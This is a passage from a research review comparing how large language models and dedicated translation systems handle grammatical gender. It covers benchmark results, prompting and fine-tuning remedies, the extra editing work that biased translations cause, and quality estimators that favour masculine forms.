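| TowerPlus, Spanish | 15 of 672 | 19.2% | 0.6% |

Removing even 20 random heads barely changed the probabilities, so the damage came from losing these particular heads rather than from weakening the model in general.

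The masculine default explains the imbalance well. A model that loses access to the pronoun falls back on the masculine form, which is wrong if the pronoun was "she" and right if it was "he". The results for stereotypes also fit this explanation. For both genders, forms that contradicted the stereotype for the job generally switched more often than forms that matched it, as one would expect if the model were returning to its usual choice of form.

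Another possibility, which Manna and colleagues leave open, is that information about "he" reaches the noun through intermediate words or through many heads at once. The ranking finds only heads that give weight to the pronoun directly, so in that case the experiment would have left most of the information in place.

Results with TowerPlus show that such routes exist, at least for "she". TowerPlus had the strongest masculine default, so if the disabled heads had been its only source of information about the pronoun, most of its feminine forms should have become masculine, but fewer than 30% did. Its information about gender is probably spread more widely through the network, which may also be why it uses pronouns better. That would make the model harder to correct by adjusting a few heads, an approach that Manna and colleagues suggest for future work but did not try.

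### Sentences from real talks

WinoMT's sentences are artificial, and the gains from several older remedies shrank on natural text. *ConGA* offers a check on material from TED talks. A linguist applied its gender labels to the English sentences and to Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART. These are the counts for people whose gender the Italian showed:

| Person in the English | TowerInstruct: masculine | Feminine | mBART: masculine | Feminine |
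|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 173 | 0 | 165 | 2 |
| Woman | 8 | 104 | 25 | 88 |
| Ambiguous | 215 | 35 | 221 | 29 |

When the English identified a woman, TowerInstruct used the right gender in 104 of 112 cases (93%), compared with 78% for mBART. The LLM had no such advantage on WinoMT's artificial sentences, where the two were almost level. One error they shared was in a sentence about women who had to stop working when they got married. Both correctly used the feminine *sposate* for "married", but then referred to the same women with the masculine pronoun *li*.

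For people of ambiguous gender there was almost no difference. TowerInstruct made 86% of them masculine and mBART 88%.

*ConGA* also reports recall of 35.4% for TowerInstruct and 29.9% for mBART on feminine forms. These figures look much worse because they count people whose gender the Italian doesn't show. Italian often omits the subject pronoun, so an English "she" may have no counterpart to judge as right or wrong.

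### Larger commercial models

The Manna papers and *ConGA* tested open models with 7 or 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Two other studies included larger models, but mainly to see which gender the models choose when given no cue.

Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, translated WinoMT into Basque, which has no separate words for "he" and "she". This left 1,827 sentences whose people could be of either gender. They had 15 systems translate them into Spanish and most of them into French. The systems included GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4, NLLB-200 and Google Translate. Every system favoured masculine forms. On average, they made housekeepers masculine more than 20 times as often as Basque labour statistics would predict, given that 96.5% of workers in that job are women. Nurse was the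 only occupation that several systems consistently made mostly feminine.

For each system, Murillo and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the share of feminine forms used for an occupation and the share of women in it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

| System | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
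| NLLB-200 (dedicated) | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.16 |

LLMs have both the highest and the lowest correlations, and the dedicated system NLLB-200 is close to GPT-5. These figures measure how much a system's choice of gender varies with the occupation, not how accurate it is, so a high correlation is not obviously good. Murillo and colleagues treat it as agreement with reality, but a system that made every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man would also score highly, while one that divided each occupation equally between men and women would show no correlation.

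Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski (2025), in *GENDER1PERSON*, used 1,000 Amazon reviews instead of sentences about occupations. A review like "I am happy that I bought this" requires a gender for the writer in Russian and Serbian, but only 1.5% of the reviews gave an explicit clue. They tested the systems entered in WMT 2025, an annual translation competition, and gave each one a score:

gender score = 100 × (masculine reviews − feminine reviews) / all reviews

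In Russian, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the writer masculine in 499 reviews and feminine in 482, a score of 1.7. A score of 100 would mean that it made every writer masculine.

| System | Russian | Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 | −3.2 |
| TowerPlus 9B | 17.1 | 36.4 |
| Claude 4 | 20.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3 | 20.7 |
| TowerPlus 72B | 40.6 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.0 | 62.5 |
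| NLLB (dedicated) | 83.6 | – |

Most of these LLMs had a much weaker masculine default than NLLB, but larger models did not always have a weaker default than smaller ones. The larger TowerPlus had a stronger masculine default than the smaller one. The default also varied with the text. TowerPlus 9B chose masculine forms for about 90% of the people in WinoMT's occupations, but for only about 59% of the reviewers to whom it gave a clear gender in Russian.

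Gemini's near-perfect balance disappears when the reviews are divided by product. In Russian it scored 77 for video games, 74 for musical instruments and 71 for car products, but −77 for baby products and −73 for beauty products. It had replaced a general masculine default with stereotypes about who buys each product, and their effects happened to cancel out across the ten categories. All the other systems with balanced totals showed similar splits. Human translators may not do much better. In an earlier study with 14 reviews per category, no translator made the reviewer of a musical instrument a woman.

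One clear advantage of the better LLMs was consistency. A translation that makes the writer a man in one sentence and a woman in the next is wrong whatever the writer's gender. This mixing affected three of Gemini's 1,000 Russian reviews and one of GPT-4.1's, compared with 189 and 188 for two online translation services, listed in the study as ONLINE-G and ONLINE-W.

Neither study measured how well these larger models match gender to "he" and "she", and neither included the strongest models of late 2026. The Manna papers give only single examples for ChatGPT. In September 2025, ChatGPT translated a farmer referred to as "she" as the masculine *il contadino*, although the feminine *la contadina* is an ordinary Italian word. In July 2026, it used the feminine *la governante* for a housekeeper whether the English used "he" or "she". This case is unusually hard because *il governante* normally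 means a ruler, so a translator would need a different noun for a man.

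## How does mitigation for large language models compare with the older methods?

Most attempts to reduce gender errors in LLMs change only the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. Prompts work best when the user knows each person's gender. In a 2024 test, a plain English instruction controlled the speaker's gender more reliably than tags or fine-tuning did in a dedicated system. When the model had to infer the gender, the best prompt brought a small LLM only about level with dedicated systems that had no mitigation. Most of these experiments used models released between 2022 and 2024, so the scores don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

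### Examples, explanations and reasoning steps

*The power of Prompts*, by Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024), provides the most direct comparison. They translated English into Catalan and Spanish and tried several prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat, an instruction-tuned LLM with 7 billion parameters. Every prompt contained five example translations. Some used ordinary sentences, some used sentences from MuST-SHE, and some used invented sentences that resemble WinoMT's but have more women and more people in jobs atypical of their gender.

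| Examples in the prompt | Catalan: gender accuracy | ΔG | Spanish: gender accuracy | ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences (baseline) | 46.4% | 25.9 | 53.3% | 23.7 |
| MuST-SHE sentences | 46.9% | 21.2 | 49.9% | 27.3 |
| MuST-SHE sentences and an explanation of gender bias | 46.9% | 19.3 | 50.6% | 23.9 |
| Invented sentences | 46.6% | 15.6 | 49.8% | 24.3 |
| Invented sentences with detailed reasoning | 55.2% | 9.1 | 60.6% | 12.9 |
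| Invented sentences with short reasoning | 58.8% | 8.4 | 65.0% | 9.7 |

Neither better examples nor an explanation of the problem raised accuracy by more than half a point, and in Spanish both lowered it. The invented sentences reduced ΔG in Catalan, but the model improved on women partly by doing worse on men.

Accuracy rose only when the examples also contained reasoning steps for working out whom the pronoun refers to, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The model then produced similar steps before translating. Brief steps joined by arrows worked better than detailed ones. In the detailed version, calling the people "human entities" instead of "agents" lowered accuracy by about one point.

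The reasoning prompt serves much the same purpose as the coreference program and word-level tags that Stafanovičs and colleagues added to a dedicated translation system, but a single model both identifies the person's gender and translates the sentence. The prompt may help because the written steps put the person's gender close to the translation, much as adding "pretty" before "baker" helped Google Translate in 2019.

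The next table compares the best prompt with dedicated systems without mitigation. The BLEU scores are for a separate set of ordinary sentences.

| System | Catalan: gender accuracy | ΔS | BLEU | Spanish: gender accuracy | ΔS | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, baseline prompt | 46.4% | 33.1 | 29.9 | 53.3% | 32.0 | 22.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, best prompt | 58.8% | 27.8 | 28.4 | 65.0% | 22.1 | 21.8 |
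| NLLB-200 | 60.9% | 28.1 | 38.6 | 67.2% | 33.9 | 27.7 |
| Google Translate | 57.1% | 23.9 | 46.0 | 70.9% | 24.3 | 30.1 |

With the prompt, the LLM came within about two points of NLLB-200, and its Spanish translations were less stereotyped. But its general translation quality was already much worse, and the prompt lowered its BLEU score by another 1.5 points in Catalan and 1.1 in Spanish. On a second set of ordinary sentences, the score fell by 2.5 and 0.2 points, respectively.

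Sant and colleagues also chose the winning prompt by its WinoMT score, and the examples in that prompt have the same structure as WinoMT's sentences. This probably inflates the gain on WinoMT. They also report an improvement on real sentences, but it is smaller on MuST-SHE, where the gender cue is not always a pronoun.

Later models such as TowerPlus, which Manna and colleagues tested, have gained more from training than Llama-2-7B-chat did from its prompt.

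### Examples chosen by what the model overlooks

A small number of examples may help more if they show the model what it usually gets wrong. Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Pronouns*, tested this on Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model that follows instructions like an LLM but has an encoder and a decoder like a dedicated system. They proceeded as follows:

1. For each WinoMT sentence, they estimated how much the pronoun had influenced the model's choice of word for the occupation. They used integrated gradients, a method that assigns each input word a share of the responsibility for an output word.
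2. They collected the sentences in which the pronoun had the least influence.
3. They drew four of these, balanced by gender and stereotype, and translated them by hand.
4. They put the four translations in front of every new request.

In Spanish, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 72.2%, and ΔS fell from 35.1 to 19.6. Four randomly chosen examples raised accuracy to 68.9%, so more than half of the gain came from having any examples. Random examples probably helped more here than in the Llama experiment because Flan-T5's baseline prompt had no examples, whereas Llama's already had five.

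In German, accuracy rose only from 67.5% to 69.8%, and ΔS moved further from zero (−1.2 to −10.4). The advantage over random examples may also be overstated. For each language, Attanasio and colleagues reported the best of three ways of translating the other person's gender in the chosen examples, but they reported only one version of the random baseline.

Some of the improvement was in vocabulary. Flan-T5 first translated "the clerk" as *el secretario* and later, correctly, as *la empleada*, probably because one of the four examples contained a clerk. The 388 balanced sentences had a similar effect on dedicated systems.

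### Naming each person's gender

If the user knows the genders of the people in a text, they can state them in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to infer them. In *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) added a short note to the prompt, such as "for the developer, use she/her; for the designer, use he/him". The note serves the same purpose as a word-level tag but requires no training.

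They first tested it on MuST-SHE sentences where the text doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, and compared it with three methods for NLLB-200. One puts "MALE:" or "FEMALE:" in front of the sentence. Another uses a gender classifier to adjust the decoder's internal state during translation. The third fine-tunes a separate system for each gender. The figures for the classifier and fine-tuning come from earlier work by Danni Liu and Jan Niehues.

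| System and method | Spanish: gender accuracy | French | Italian | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, no gender given | 53.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | – |
| NLLB-200, prefix | 77.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% | +0.1 to +0.5 |
| NLLB-200, classifier | 82.8% | 79.4% | 83.6% | −1.1 to −0.3 |
| NLLB-200, fine-tuning | 86.9% | 85.0% | 87.8% | −1.3 to −0.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, no gender given | 54.8% | 54.3% | 54.1% | – |
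| Llama 2 70B, instruction | 94.9% | 94.0% | 89.8% | +0.5 to +1.4 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, no gender given | 54.0% | 56.7% | 51.9% | – |
| ChatGPT 3.5, instruction | 96.5% | 95.3% | 94.4% | +0.6 to +1.8 |

All three models started at similar accuracy, and the LLMs improved most. Size may explain part of their advantage, because this version of NLLB-200 has only 0.6 billion parameters. A version with 1.3 billion reached 81.2% in French and 84.7% in Italian with the same prefix.

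These accuracies are also somewhat too high, because they count only gendered words that match a reference translation. On another test set, Lee and colleagues had an LLM judge all of ChatGPT's Spanish translations. It rated 94.7% of those with matching words as correct, but only 79.9% of those without.

Instructions about several people worked less well. On sentences with up to three people of unknown gender, ChatGPT used masculine forms correctly in at least 96% of cases in each language, but feminine forms in 92.3% of cases in Spanish, 81.0% in French and 77.9% in Italian. Both LLMs did worse on sentences with a man and a woman than on sentences with two people of the same gender.

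WinoMT shows how the gender of one person in a sentence affects how the other is translated. Lee and colleagues gave the person without a pronoun the opposite gender from the other person, then scored the translations of both. They also tested their contrastive training method from 2023.

| Spanish | Correct for the pronoun's person | Correct for the other person |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 72.0% | 34.0% |
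| NLLB-200 with contrastive training | 91.2% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 62.4% | 41.6% |
| ChatGPT 3.5, told the other person's gender | 39.2% | 93.9% |
| ChatGPT 3.5, told both genders | 84.3% | 91.1% |

NLLB-200's 3.0% result suggests that the trained system gave almost everyone the pronoun's gender, the shortcut that Naik and colleagues suspected in their own systems. The result does not show a failure to follow an instruction, because NLLB-200 received no information about the gender assigned to the other person.

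ChatGPT had a different problem. When told only the other person's gender, it became much less accurate on the person whose gender a pronoun in the sentence already showed. Giving it both genders largely solved this, but someone then has to supply information that the pronoun already contains.

On MT-GenEval, where the gender cue is in the previous sentence, contrastive training was more accurate for women than ChatGPT with an instruction for translations into Spanish (97.0% against 94.4%) and Italian (91.4% against 81.2%), but not French (87.5% against 89.7%). Contrastive training lowered NLLB-200's BLEU score by 2.4 to 6.3 points, while ChatGPT's changed by less than one point. In the 2023 experiments with SMaLL-100, contrastive training had not reduced quality.

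Lee and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to infer the gender from the previous sentence and state it before translating. Accuracy for women was then 90.4% in Spanish, 88.0% in French and 76.3% in Italian. This was on average about three points higher than with examples alone, but lower than when the prompt supplied the gender.

### Requesting both versions

When a person's gender is unknown, Google's rewriter turns a finished translation into a second version with the other gender, whereas an LLM can write both versions at once. In *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues (2023) gave Llama 2 70B eight examples, each with an English sentence and its masculine and feminine translations.

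On short sentences like "I have friends who are orphans", the feminine versions scored over 10 BLEU points higher than NLLB-200's translations when both were compared with feminine references. The comparison favored the feminine versions because NLLB-200 produced only one translation and had no instruction to make it feminine.

Llama was less reliable at preserving gender when the source specified it. On real English sentences that identify a person's gender, an ordinary request gave 50.0% accuracy in Spanish and 67.8% in German. In the "feminine" versions, accuracy fell to 34.2% and 52.4%, probably because the model also made some of the men feminine, though they should have stayed masculine in both versions.

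Llama also sometimes produced only one version or none, so a product based on this method would need a final check like Google's. Sánchez and colleagues excluded the sentences where this happened from this test.

Asking for alternatives does not guarantee a balanced result either. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which ChatGPT was prompted for every possible Italian translation "in terms of gender". According to Sant and colleagues' summary, the output was still biased despite this explicit request.

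### Neutral wording and new word endings

Users can also prompt a model for translations that avoid masculine and feminine forms for people. In Italian, a translator can replace the masculine *amici* ("friends") with *persone amiche*, roughly "people who are friends". The feminine ending of *amiche* agrees with the word *persone*, whatever the people's gender. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) tested such rephrasing with GPT-4, using three examples per prompt. Sant and colleagues cite it as evidence of GPT-4's potential for gender-neutral translation.

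Rephrasing can be wordy, and some people prefer new endings that explicitly include non-binary people. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, tested two sets of such endings in Italian. One uses an asterisk, as in *amic\**, and the other uses a schwa, as in *sciamanə* ("shaman"). They found no dedicated translation system that supported these forms and no data for training one. The closest precedent is the placeholders that Saunders and colleagues tried in 2020.

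The next table shows results for the asterisk. "Correct" is the share of gendered words in the reference that the model produced with the right new ending. "Misplaced" is the number of wrong uses per 100 such words.

| Model | Instruction only: correct | Misplaced | Best prompt with examples: correct | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 46 | 55.9% | 45 |
| Mixtral | 13.4% | 52 | 49.0% | 84 |
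| Llama 2 70B | 0.3% | 17 | 5.4% | 18 |
| TowerInstruct | 0% | 0 | 9.7% | 13 |

Examples helped every model, but even GPT-4 put the new ending on almost as many wrong words as right ones. Mixtral translated "I hope the shaman can help us" as *Sperə che lə sciamanə possa aiutarci*, also changing the verb *spero* ("I hope"), which does not mark gender. TowerInstruct, the only one of the four specialised for translation, never used the new endings without examples. Its translation tuning data contained almost none of these characters.

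Results in French were also poor. *FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) tested four open LLMs with up to 70 billion parameters on sentences about people referred to as "he", "she" or singular "they". The models almost never used the neutral French pronoun *iel*, even with prompts tailored to the task.

### Can a tuned dedicated model catch up with GPT-4?

Zahraei and Emami's fine-tuned mBART-50 model outscored GPT-4 largely because of how they scored sentences with unclear gender. Their sentences with a clear answer allow a fairer comparison. In one, translated from Indonesian, an uncle is an astronaut, an aunt is a chef, and one of them often prepares food in zero gravity, so the correct pronoun is "he".

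Across six languages, mBART-50 chose the right pronoun in an average of 42% of these sentences before fine-tuning and 79% afterwards. GPT-4 averaged 88%, so fine-tuning closed about four-fifths of the gap. Fine-tuning also worked in Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in the training data, and training only on Indonesian still gave an average of 72% across the six languages.

GPT-4 rarely left out part of a sentence, whereas one version of NLLB-200 did so in about a third of the sentences where the gender was clear. When the gender was unclear, GPT-4 did not do well, even counting "they" as a neutral answer. In sentences designed to invite stereotypes, it wrote "he" or "she" 82% of the time, compared with 95% for Google Translate.

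On ordinary text, the tuned model's COMET score was 0.14 to 0.21 lower than the original model's in every language. The original model scored between −0.42 and 0.24.

### Training and steering the LLM itself

Users have to repeat a prompt with every request because it doesn't change the model. Fine-tuning does change it, as in Scholz and colleagues' training with 800 gender examples.

Preference training is another option, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. For "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy", the better German translation would have *die Ärztin* and the worse one *der Arzt*. *ConGA* suggests that its annotated translations could provide such pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), but does not try this. DPO minimises

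*L* = −log *σ*(*β* × [log(*π*(*y*<sub>w</sub>) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>)) − log(*π*(*y*<sub>l</sub>) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>))])

Here *π* is the probability that the model gives a translation, *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability before training, *y*<sub>w</sub> is the better translation and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the worse one. The function *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly changes from the original probabilities affect the loss.

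With *β* = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.693. If training doubles the probability of *die Ärztin* and halves that of *der Arzt*, the loss falls to 0.626. Using pairs of translations that differ only in gender would focus this training on the gender error. But when a sentence is ambiguous, neither gender is better, so the preferred translation would have to differ in some other way, such as by using neutral wording.

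Researchers have used DPO to reduce gender bias outside translation. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applied it to LLMs in general, and *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used it to train a model that rewrites biased sentences while keeping their meaning. These experiments can't show how DPO would affect translation quality, or whether it would make a model use feminine forms for the wrong people.

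Activation steering changes the model's internal state as it generates text. The classifier that adjusted NLLB-200's decoder did something similar in a dedicated translation system. It worked better than a prefix but worse than fine-tuning. The closest test in LLM translation is Limisiewicz and colleagues' permanent edit to ALMA-R's weights, which reduced stereotyping but also lowered translation quality. Manna and colleagues found that the attention heads most sensitive to "she" are largely the same across target languages, so one adjustment might work for several languages.

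### The methods side by side

The table pairs three older methods with their LLM counterparts.

| Method | Data needed | Access to weights | Cost in translation quality | Control over neutral forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender tag (dedicated) | Tagged training data, or none for a simple prefix | Yes, except for a prefix | Small | Placeholders in a 2020 prototype |
| Instruction about gender (LLM) | None | No | None found by Lee and colleagues | Possible, but with many misplaced endings |
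| Balanced fine-tuning (dedicated) | As few as 388 sentences | Yes | About 1 to 2 BLEU points if stopped early | Only forms in the training data |
| Tuning on gender examples (LLM) | 800 examples in the study by Scholz and colleagues | Yes | No comparable figure | Only if the examples include them |
| Rewriter (dedicated) | Millions of automatically edited sentences for Google's | Not to the translation system | Little, since the other words stay the same | Singular "they" in English |
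| Request for two versions (LLM) | Eight examples | No | Feminine versions 1.4 BLEU points below masculine ones on ordinary text | A separate prompt can ask for neutral wording |

The main practical advantage of LLMs is that users can control gender without training data or access to the weights. Rewriters still have the advantage of leaving the rest of the translation unchanged.

It would be tempting to rank the methods by how much they raised accuracy, but the size of a gain depends heavily on the experiment. These are four of the Spanish results:

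| Method | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompt, Llama-2-7B-chat | 53.3% | 65.0% | 11.7 | 25% |
| Four chosen examples, Flan-T5 | 65.1% | 72.2% | 7.1 | 20% |
| Contrastive training, NLLB-200 | 72.0% | 91.2% | 19.2 | 69% |
| Instruction about the speaker, ChatGPT 3.5 | 54.0% | 96.5% | 42.5 | 92% |

The last method has by far the largest gain, but ChatGPT received the answer in the prompt, while the other three systems had to find it in the sentence. The method was also tested on talks instead of sentences about occupations. Contrastive training has the next largest gain, but the score doesn't measure its effect on the other person.

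Even the scores without mitigation are uncertain. For GPT-3.5 on WinoMT in Spanish, Attanasio and colleagues measured 55.2% and Lee and colleagues measured 62.4%. This 7.2-point difference is as large as the gain from the four chosen examples. For NLLB-200 with 1.3 billion parameters, Sant and colleagues report 67.2% and Lee and colleagues report 72.0%. Most of this gap could come from leaving out WinoMT's 240 neutral sentences, which would raise 67.2% to 71.6% if all of them had counted as errors.

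A fair ranking would require mitigated LLMs and mitigated dedicated translation systems to translate the same sentences with the same information about gender. Lee and colleagues' test on the speaker's gender comes closest. The LLMs did better in that test, but Llama 2 had more than 100 times as many parameters as the dedicated system.

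## Do gains on test sets reach the people who use translations?

A higher score on a test set helps users only if they have fewer errors to correct. The best evidence on how much work those errors create comes from a 2024 experiment, in which people took about twice as long to correct Google Translate's output when it had to refer to a woman as when it had to refer to a man. Automatic scores hardly predicted which sentences needed the extra work. The experiment tested only one system, so it can't show how much of that work any debiasing method would save.

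### Correcting a translation for a woman and for a man

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, recruited 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students. The study was meant to imitate the situation of someone who needs a text about themselves, such as a biography, in another language. Participants made essential corrections to Google Translate's Italian, Spanish or German translations of English sentences. These included any changes needed to refer to people as women in some sentences and as men in others.

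Each set had 250 sentences for each gender. Where the English left the gender ambiguous, one person corrected the translation to refer to a woman and another corrected it to refer to a man, so nobody worked faster because they had already seen the sentence. Where the English gave the gender, the set had a "she" version and a "he" version of each sentence. Everyone corrected about 15 sentences of each kind, and the software recorded their time and edits.

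| Set | Time: feminine | Masculine | Edits per 100 words: feminine | Masculine | Sentences changed: feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender given in the English | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 8.2 | 5.2 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, speaker's gender not given | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 8.1 | 3.2 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, ambiguous biographies | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 16.5 | 5.5 | 243 | 70 |
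| Spanish, ambiguous biographies | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 14.9 | 5.8 | 242 | 93 |
| German, ambiguous biographies | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 15.6 | 2.5 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, ambiguous biographies, students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 13.2 | 1.8 | 242 | 38 |
| Average | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 8 min | 12.7 | 4.0 | 221 | 64 |

On average, the feminine versions took 79 minutes longer, or about 19 seconds per sentence. They needed 3.2 times as many edits, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as four times. Most masculine versions needed no correction because Google Translate had already used masculine forms. The students' results best isolate the effect of gender, because the students changed little except gendered words, while the professionals also improved the wording.

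Every sentence in the experiment mentioned someone whose gender the translation had to show. Such sentences are less common in ordinary text, so the average difference there would be smaller. But the participants knew both languages and were looking for gender errors. A woman who can't read Italian well may not notice that her translated biography calls her *il professore*, so the error stays in the text.

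### The price of the extra work, and whether scores predict it

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what a customer would pay for the corrections, using the three Italian sets that professionals had worked on. They assumed a full rate of €0.09 per English word and an average set of 5,629 words. Under one published payment scheme, a translator who corrects machine output receives 35% of the full rate if the text needs up to 10 edits per 100 words, and 40% if it needs between 10 and 20. The feminine versions averaged 10.92 edits per 100 words and the masculine ones 4.60, so the customer would pay €202.63 for a feminine set and €177.30 for a masculine one. Under a fixed rate per word, both would cost €177.30, and the translator would not be paid for the extra edits.

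The €25 difference depends on the feminine average being just above 10 edits per 100 words. If the three sets were priced separately, two would cost the same for both genders, because their feminine versions needed only about eight edits per 100 words. The prices are therefore best read as an illustration, unlike the times and edits, which were measured.

To see whether automatic scores reflect this work, the team calculated two BLEU scores for each translation, one against a feminine reference and one against a masculine reference. They compared the gap between the two scores with the gap in human effort. The correlation was −0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time. It should be negative, because better translations have higher BLEU scores and need fewer edits, but both values are close to zero. The BLEU gap accounts for only about 4% of the variation in extra edits (0.19² = 0.036). COMET scores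 reflected the gap in human effort even less well.

This result covers individual sentences from a single system, and it concerns BLEU and COMET rather than gender accuracy on WinoMT or minimal pair accuracy. A remedy that greatly improves a system's average score could still save users a lot of work. To find out, researchers would have to have people correct the same system's output with and without the remedy.

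### What researchers usually test

Experiments with users are rare. Of the 133 papers in the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues, 40 involved people in the evaluation. In 27 of those, people checked a system's output. Another 12 surveyed people the errors might affect, and one worked with a community from the start. All the surveys dealt with non-binary language, so they provide little evidence about what other users want.

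The other counts show how narrow the tests are. The review found 118 papers that work on single sentences, although a person's gender is often clear only from the surrounding text, and 105 that treat gender as binary. English-German appears in 58 papers, English-French in 47 and English-Spanish in 46, while most language pairs appear in only one or two. The counts cover one database, the ACL Anthology, through December 2024, so they leave out the newest tests of LLMs.

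The review also lists 11 popular test sets, all of which involve English. Five consist entirely of artificial sentences, and only two include any text beyond the sentence itself. When Stanovsky and colleagues introduced WinoMT, one of the five, they warned that artificial sentences might add biases of their own and that systems could probably overfit to them. Consistent with that warning, Lee and colleagues later found that most of the gain from fine-tuning on template sentences disappeared on sentences from Wikipedia.

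In *Current State-of-the-Art of Bias Detection and Mitigation in Machine Translation*, Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki (2024) looked for work on African and European languages. German and Spanish each appeared in 14 of the papers they found, and Amharic, Somali and Hausa appeared in none. They screened only the first five pages of results from the ACL Anthology, so their search was not exhaustive. At least one test set in the 2025 review, MiTTenS, includes Amharic. The stereotypes in many tests also come from US labour statistics, which may not suit other countries. Murillo and colleagues instead used Basque statistics for translation from Basque.

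Tests that start from English can miss errors between two languages that both mark gender. In August 2024, Savoldi and colleagues translated into German an Italian sentence in which a man recalls wanting to be *un ballerino sexy*, "a sexy dancer", since he was a boy. The Italian is masculine, but DeepL and Google Translate wrote the feminine *eine sexy Tänzerin*. ChatGPT and Gemini kept the dancer male. The example shows a stereotype overriding grammar that a word-for-word translation would have preserved, but a single sentence can't establish that LLMs are better at avoiding such errors.

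Tests based on occupations miss other kinds of assumption. The same team asked the four systems to translate "The girl met with her partner" and "The boy met with his partner" into Italian, German and French. The partner was a man in all 12 translations of the girl's sentence and in 10 of the 12 translations of the boy's, so the results probably reflect a masculine default more than an assumption that couples consist of a man and a woman.

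### Can gender bias be fixed?

The review found no clearly best remedy among those in 51 papers, partly because the remedies address different problems and researchers usually test each one on data chosen for that remedy's purpose. Many of the remedies also cover only a few languages.

Savoldi and colleagues go further and argue that no single technical fix is likely to be enough. They give three main reasons:

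- Researchers do not agree on what an unbiased system would do. For an ambiguous sentence, it might offer two versions, use neutral wording or ask the user, and people who use the system can reasonably prefer different answers.
- Language keeps changing. A system trained mostly on older text has seen few examples of new pronouns and word endings.
- The bias comes partly from inequality outside the system, which better training cannot remove.

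These arguments are strongest for ambiguous sentences. But when the English uses "she", a translation that makes that person a man is wrong, whatever one's view of fair language. Researchers have also reduced such errors substantially. In German, Saunders and Byrne's lattice rescoring and Choubey and colleagues' filtered self-training both did so with almost no loss of BLEU.

The review notes that even WinoMT's sentences are open to more than one interpretation. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" is meant to be the developer but could conceivably be the designer. This ambiguity probably affects a minority of sentences, since people nearly always gave the intended answer for the Winogender part of the test.

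One can therefore accept the review's conclusion and still expect technical progress on part of the problem. In the 2024 experiment, feminine translations took 36% longer to correct than masculine ones, even when the English gave the gender. A system that always followed that cue should remove most of the difference. It would do little for the other sets, where the feminine versions took 76% to 334% longer, because those sentences contain no cue. Users would still have to supply the gender or choose between versions.

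### When quality scores favour masculine translations

Zaranis and colleagues found that the quality estimators that help systems choose among candidate translations tend to favour masculine forms. Developers also use these estimators to discard poor sentence pairs from training data, so the preference could partly undo the effect of methods that reduce gender bias.

To measure it, the team used pairs of human translations that differ only in gender. If the English doesn't give the gender, both are equally good, so the ratio

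*r* = score of the feminine translation / score of the masculine translation

should be 1. It was usually a little lower, and most estimators also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones. In the tests reported in *FairQE*, the ratio for an estimator called COMETKiwi 22 ranged from 0.978 to 0.994 across six languages, although a larger version fell to 0.903 in French.

Small differences in scores can matter when a cut-off decides which translations are kept. Zaranis and colleagues applied a typical threshold of 0.8 to Italian translations of ambiguous sentences, using the largest COMETKiwi model. The filter kept 75% of the masculine versions and 63% of the feminine ones. Saunders and Byrne found 2.4 masculine sentences for every feminine one in their English-German data. A filter that kept the same shares of such a collection would raise the ratio to 2.4 × 75 / 63, or about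 2.9. Zaranis and colleagues did not train a system on the filtered data, so the filter's effect on translations is unknown.

Estimators also make mistakes when the gender is known. The next table shows how often five of them failed to score the correct translation higher, averaged over eight languages. The ratio is the error rate for women divided by the error rate for men.

| Estimator | Cue in the same sentence: errors | Ratio | Cue in the previous sentence: errors | Ratio |
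|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 | 19% | 6.68 |
| COMETKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 14% | 4.85 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 | 24% | 7.03 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 28% | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 | 44% | 2.64 |

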